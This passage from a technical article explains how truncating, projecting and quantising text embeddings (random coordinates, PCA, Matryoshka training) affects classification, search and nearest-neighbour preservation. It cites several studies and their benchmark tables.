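| 128 | 0.08 |
| 64 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.35 |

The error is smaller for similar texts. Rescaling the shortened vectors to length 1 multiplies the error by about 1 − c², where c is the cosine between the full vectors. For two texts with a cosine of 0.8, keeping a random half of the dimensions gives an error of about 0.01. A document with a cosine of 0.8 to the query will therefore almost always still rank above one with 0.7, but could easily swap places with one at 0.79.

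Removing half of the coordinates hardly changes the cosine for the same reason that an opinion poll works. A random half of the voters gives nearly the same result as all of them, even though no voter is a copy of another. If the 1,024 coordinates are uncorrelated, no linear formula can predict the 512 that we removed from the 512 that we kept, so their information is lost. A stable cosine therefore doesn't prove that the coordinates are duplicates. To test for duplicates, researchers could try to predict each removed coordinate from the remaining ones on new texts.

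The formula also suggests that the number of coordinates left matters more than the percentage removed. Keeping ten percent leaves E5-Mistral with 410 coordinates and an error of about 0.05, but leaves Paraphrase-MiniLM with 38 and an error of about 0.15. Other factors must also matter, because when *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) cut five models to the same sizes, those that started with 4,096 coordinates generally lost less than those that started with 2,048 to 2,560. All five kept at least 88 percent of their search score with 256 coordinates, but the weakest kept only 62.5 percent with 64.

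Real embeddings don't always spread their values evenly. Inkiriwang, Bölücü and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need All Those Dimensions?*, found that one to three of E5's 1,024 coordinates dominate the cosine, whereas a classifier trained on the same vectors gives weight to many more. Keeping a random half of the coordinates can therefore change the cosine a lot, depending on whether that half includes the dominant ones. The ranking may still change little, because a coordinate with nearly the same large value for every text adds nearly the same amount to every cosine. Inkiriwang and colleagues recommend random projection, which replaces the coordinates with a smaller number of random mixtures of all of them, so the result doesn't depend on which coordinates we keep.

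Small errors matter more when a task needs many correct decisions in a row. Takeshita and colleagues also removed half the dimensions of the last-layer vector that two language models use to predict the next token. The accuracy of one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 76 percent to about 1 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If each token had a 97 percent chance of being right, a 150-token solution would be entirely right only about 1 percent of the time.

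They count SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, among the tasks that survive because Llama's score only fell from 51.87 to 50.07, but the shortened models probably did no better than calling every question unanswerable. The scores of Llama and Qwen 2.5 7B both fell to 50.07 whichever half of the dimensions was removed, and 50.07 percent of the questions in the test's standard evaluation set (5,945 of 11,873) have no answer.

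### Classification needs fewer coordinates than search

Many newer embedding models take an instruction along with the text, such as "Classify the sentiment" or "Retrieve semantically similar text", and produce a different embedding for each instruction. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, shortened the embeddings of several such models much further than Takeshita and colleagues did. gte-Qwen2 scored 87.2 on classification with all 3,584 coordinates and 85.7 with only the first 8. With only two it scored 76.3, slightly more than E5-large did with all 1,024 of its coordinates.

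Removing dimensions lowered search and sentence similarity scores much more. With 8 coordinates left, gte-Qwen2's search score fell from 69.2 to 4.8 and its similarity score from 84.8 to 66.5. The effect on clustering was in between. With 128 coordinates left, gte-Qwen2 lost only about 0.9 points on clustering, but E5-large, which uses short fixed prefixes instead of instructions, lost about 13.

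Part of the difference comes from the tasks themselves. Most of the classification tasks have two possible answers, such as positive or negative, and a trained classifier can learn how each coordinate relates to the answer. If the instruction makes sentiment the main difference between the embeddings, almost every coordinate will reflect it a little, and a few are enough to recover it. Search has to distinguish one relevant passage from hundreds of similar ones, with no training on the right answers.

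In *Few Dimensions are Enough*, Fukuhata and Kano (2025) found the same thing after training BERT separately for each of eight tasks. For sentiment, the best pair of coordinates they tried gave 94.2 percent accuracy, compared with 94.8 percent for all 768. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the best pair gave only 75.1 percent, compared with 83.2 percent for all 768.

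### Intrinsic dimension

Tsukagoshi and Sasano suspected that the instructions change how redundant an embedding is. They embedded 10,000 Wikipedia texts with the instructions for each type of task, then measured IsoScore and intrinsic dimension. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which we can move a short distance from a point while staying among the data. For example, a circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 because we can only move along it, even though we need two coordinates to draw it.

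They used an estimator called TwoNN, which compares each text's distance to its nearest neighbour, r₁, with its distance to the second nearest, r₂. If the data are locally uniform with d dimensions, the chance that r₂/r₁ exceeds x is x⁻ᵈ. In one dimension, r₂ is more than twice r₁ in half of cases. In 20 dimensions, this happens in about one case in a million. The estimator finds the d that best fits the observed ratios.

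IsoScore is a rescaled participation ratio, so we can convert it back into a rough number of directions:

| Embeddings | Intrinsic dimension | IsoScore | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2, classification | 22.0 | 0.005 | 20 |
| gte-Qwen2, clustering | 10.8 | 0.006 | 22 |
| gte-Qwen2, search passages | 35.9 | 0.081 | 292 |
| gte-Qwen2, similarity | 38.5 | 0.078 | 282 |
| E5-large, passages | 38.5 | 0.198 | 203 |

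The same model, given the same texts, spreads its embeddings over about 14 times as many directions for search as for classification. This fits the finding that classification needs fewer coordinates. Tsukagoshi and Sasano also found that larger models have lower IsoScores, but this is partly because IsoScore measures spread relative to the number of coordinates. For example, E5-large has a higher IsoScore than gte-Qwen2, even though gte-Qwen2's search embeddings cover more directions.

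We can't determine from either measure how many coordinates to keep. Clustering embeddings have a lower intrinsic dimension than classification embeddings but need more coordinates, probably because the clustering tasks sort texts into many categories, such as internet forums or fields of research. An intrinsic dimension of 36 doesn't mean that 36 coordinates are enough for search either, because data on a curved surface can need many more coordinates than the surface has dimensions.

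### First coordinates, random coordinates or principal components

Tsukagoshi and Sasano also compared different ways of shortening gte-Qwen2's embeddings:

| Task | What they kept | 8 | 64 | 512 | Full embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | First coordinates | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 87.2 |
| Classification | Random coordinates | 85.4 | 86.8 | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| Classification | Top components | 85.2 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
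| Clustering | First coordinates | 56.1 | 67.4 | 68.1 | 68.4 |
| Clustering | Random coordinates | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.2 | 68.4 |
| Clustering | Top components | 62.9 | 68.5 | 68.3 | 68.4 |
| Search | First coordinates | 4.8 | 56.1 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| Search | Random coordinates | 5.0 | 55.0 | 67.4 | 69.2 |
| Search | Top components | 15.3 | 56.2 | 68.0 | 69.2 |
| Similarity | First coordinates | 66.5 | 80.2 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
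| Similarity | Random coordinates | 63.5 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 84.8 |
| Similarity | Top components | 61.9 | 80.2 | 85.3 | 84.8 |

Keeping the first coordinates works about as well as keeping random ones. We would expect this, because ordinary training does not reward a model for putting important information at the start of the vector.

If a few directions hold most of the useful variation, the top principal components should do better than either. They clearly do for search and clustering when we keep only 8 dimensions, but the advantage mostly disappears by 64. Takeshita and colleagues compared a random half of the coordinates with the same number of top principal components, and the principal components did better in 10 of 12 comparisons. Both exceptions were in search. Contriever kept 87.3 percent of its score with random coordinates and 77.3 percent with PCA, while E5-large kept 95.9 percent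 with random coordinates and 90.6 percent with PCA.

The texts used to fit PCA may explain these exceptions. Takeshita and colleagues fitted it to 20,000 sentences from a dataset for testing inference between sentences, which may vary in different ways from search queries. *More Than Efficiency* (2026) tested nine models on 14 datasets and fitted PCA to queries from the same domain as the search task. The shortened embeddings beat the full ones in 95 of the 126 model-dataset pairs. When PCA was fitted to both queries and documents, they did so in only 71.

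Removing directions in which queries hardly vary could improve a search engine. If every query has nearly the same value in some direction, that direction raises or lowers each document's score by almost the same amount for every query. Removing it takes away a bias unrelated to relevance.

### Matryoshka training

Developers can also train a model so that the start of the vector works by itself. *Matryoshka Representation Learning* (2022) introduced this method, named after Russian nesting dolls. Instead of computing the training loss only for the full embedding, it adds up the losses for several shortened versions. For a model with 768 coordinates, this might be

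L = L₆₄ + L₁₂₈ + L₂₅₆ + L₅₁₂ + L₇₆₈

where Lₘ is the usual loss computed from the first m coordinates. The first 64 coordinates appear in all five terms, so they have to hold whatever is most useful for telling texts apart. The last 256 appear only in L₇₆₈ and can add finer detail.

Matryoshka training partly determines the axes. A rotation that mixes coordinate 10 with coordinate 700 changes the Matryoshka loss but not the ordinary contrastive loss. Rotating the first 64 coordinates among themselves, however, changes none of the five terms in the Matryoshka loss, and the same is true within each later block. In this example, the number of free rotation angles falls from 294,528 to 77,440. Coordinate 80 therefore belongs to the block from 65 to 128, but the loss doesn't give it a meaning of its own.

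The order of the blocks is related to topic. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) measured how often a text's nearest neighbours belong to the same detailed category, using Wikipedia and a collection of research papers. In three Matryoshka models, neighbours shared a category more often when the first coordinates were kept than when the same number of shuffled coordinates or final coordinates were kept. The advantage was largest when only a small part of the vector remained.

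Ordinary embeddings also work well after shortening. *To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2026) shortened the embeddings of models with and without Matryoshka training in the same way. The ordinary models were competitive and often better unless at least 80 percent of the coordinates were removed. SBERT's *Matryoshka Embeddings*, a guide to training such models, gives an example in the range where the training helps. With 8.3 percent of the coordinates left, the Matryoshka model kept 98.4 percent of its performance, while the standard model kept 96.5 percent.

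### Fewer coordinates and fewer bits

Embeddings usually store each coordinate as a 32-bit number. Quantisation saves space by using fewer bits, sometimes just one to record whether the value is above or below zero. Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026) combined quantisation with shorter vectors in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*. A full gte-Qwen2 embedding has 3,584 coordinates and takes 3,584 × 32 = 114,688 bits, so 0.1 percent of that is about 115 bits, enough for 32 coordinates with two bits each.

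For their PCA version, Kisako and colleagues applied a random rotation to the principal components before quantising them. PCA concentrates most of the variance in a few coordinates, which works badly with a quantiser that treats each coordinate separately. The rotation evens out the variances without changing any distances, but it also turns each coordinate into a random mixture of components, which would make the coordinates harder to interpret.

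The following table shows how much of its original score gte-Qwen2 kept with this method:

| Storage limit | Classification | Clustering | Search | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100.0% | 100.2% | 98.9% | 100.5% |
| 1% | 100.0% | 100.1% | 95.3% | 100.4% |
| 0.1% | 100.0% | 98.1% | 52.1% | 86.6% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 77.6% | 5.9% | 49.1% |

The figures are slightly optimistic because each is the best result among several combinations of length and precision. Even so, a classifier does almost as well with the smallest embeddings as with the full vectors. These embeddings have two coordinates of four bits each, so only 256 different ones are possible.

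This result also helps explain why classification scores with PCA never rose above 85.4 in the earlier comparison, even with 1,024 components. Kisako and colleagues fitted PCA separately to each dataset and kept 100 percent of the score with eight components from the same model. The earlier loss may therefore have come from how PCA was fitted. Tsukagoshi and Sasano had suggested that PCA itself distorts structures that matter for classification.

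Kisako and colleagues' results also suggest that Matryoshka training isn't what makes embeddings robust. Using the first coordinates and 1 percent of the storage, gte-Qwen2, which didn't have this training, kept 96.0 percent of its search score, while Nomic, which did, kept 66.0 percent. The comparison puts Nomic at a disadvantage because its vectors are shorter, so 1 percent of the storage is 245 bits, compared with 1,146 for gte-Qwen2.

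### Which texts lose their neighbours

An average score can stay almost the same while some texts fare much worse than others. In *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026) counted how many of each text's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same after the embeddings were shortened with PCA. For film-review sentences embedded with MiniLM, a model with 384 coordinates, an average of 7.2 neighbours stayed the same with 256 components, 6.3 with 128 and 3.8 with 32.

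So the neighbours change a lot even when benchmark scores barely change. With 128 components, the same model's score fell by only 0.034 in a search test with scientific claims. A search score depends only on where the relevant documents rank, so irrelevant documents can change places with each other without affecting it.

Two properties of the full embedding helped to predict which texts would keep their neighbours. One is the share of a text's squared length that lies along the kept components. If we keep the first two of three components, a text with the scores (3, 1, 1) keeps 10/11 of its squared length. A text with the scores (1, 1, 3) keeps only 2/11, so its neighbours are likely to change. The other property is contrast, which is how much closer the ten nearest neighbours are than the next twenty. If the next twenty are almost as close, a small error can move some of them into the top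 ten.

Loganathan and colleagues found that the kept share and contrast were both associated with keeping neighbours in all eight combinations of model and method they tested, including those with older word vectors. The associations were mostly modest, with correlations of 0.08 to 0.57 for the kept share and 0.13 to 0.38 for contrast after accounting for other properties. Texts in crowded regions also kept more of their neighbours, but crowding added almost nothing to the prediction once the kept share and contrast were known.

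One of the models, Nomic, produces Matryoshka embeddings, so PCA can be compared with simply keeping the first coordinates. With 128 of the 768 dimensions, the first coordinates preserved 6.0 of the ten neighbours and PCA preserved 4.9. PCA keeps as much variance as possible, whereas Matryoshka training directly optimises the first coordinates to place related texts close together.

Loganathan and colleagues then tried giving more components to the texts that needed them most. In the search test, queries in sparse regions got 128 components and the others got 32, for an average of 80. This scored 0.062 lower than giving every query 80. The first few dozen components matter most, so the queries that dropped from 80 to 32 probably lost more than the others gained by going from 80 to 128.
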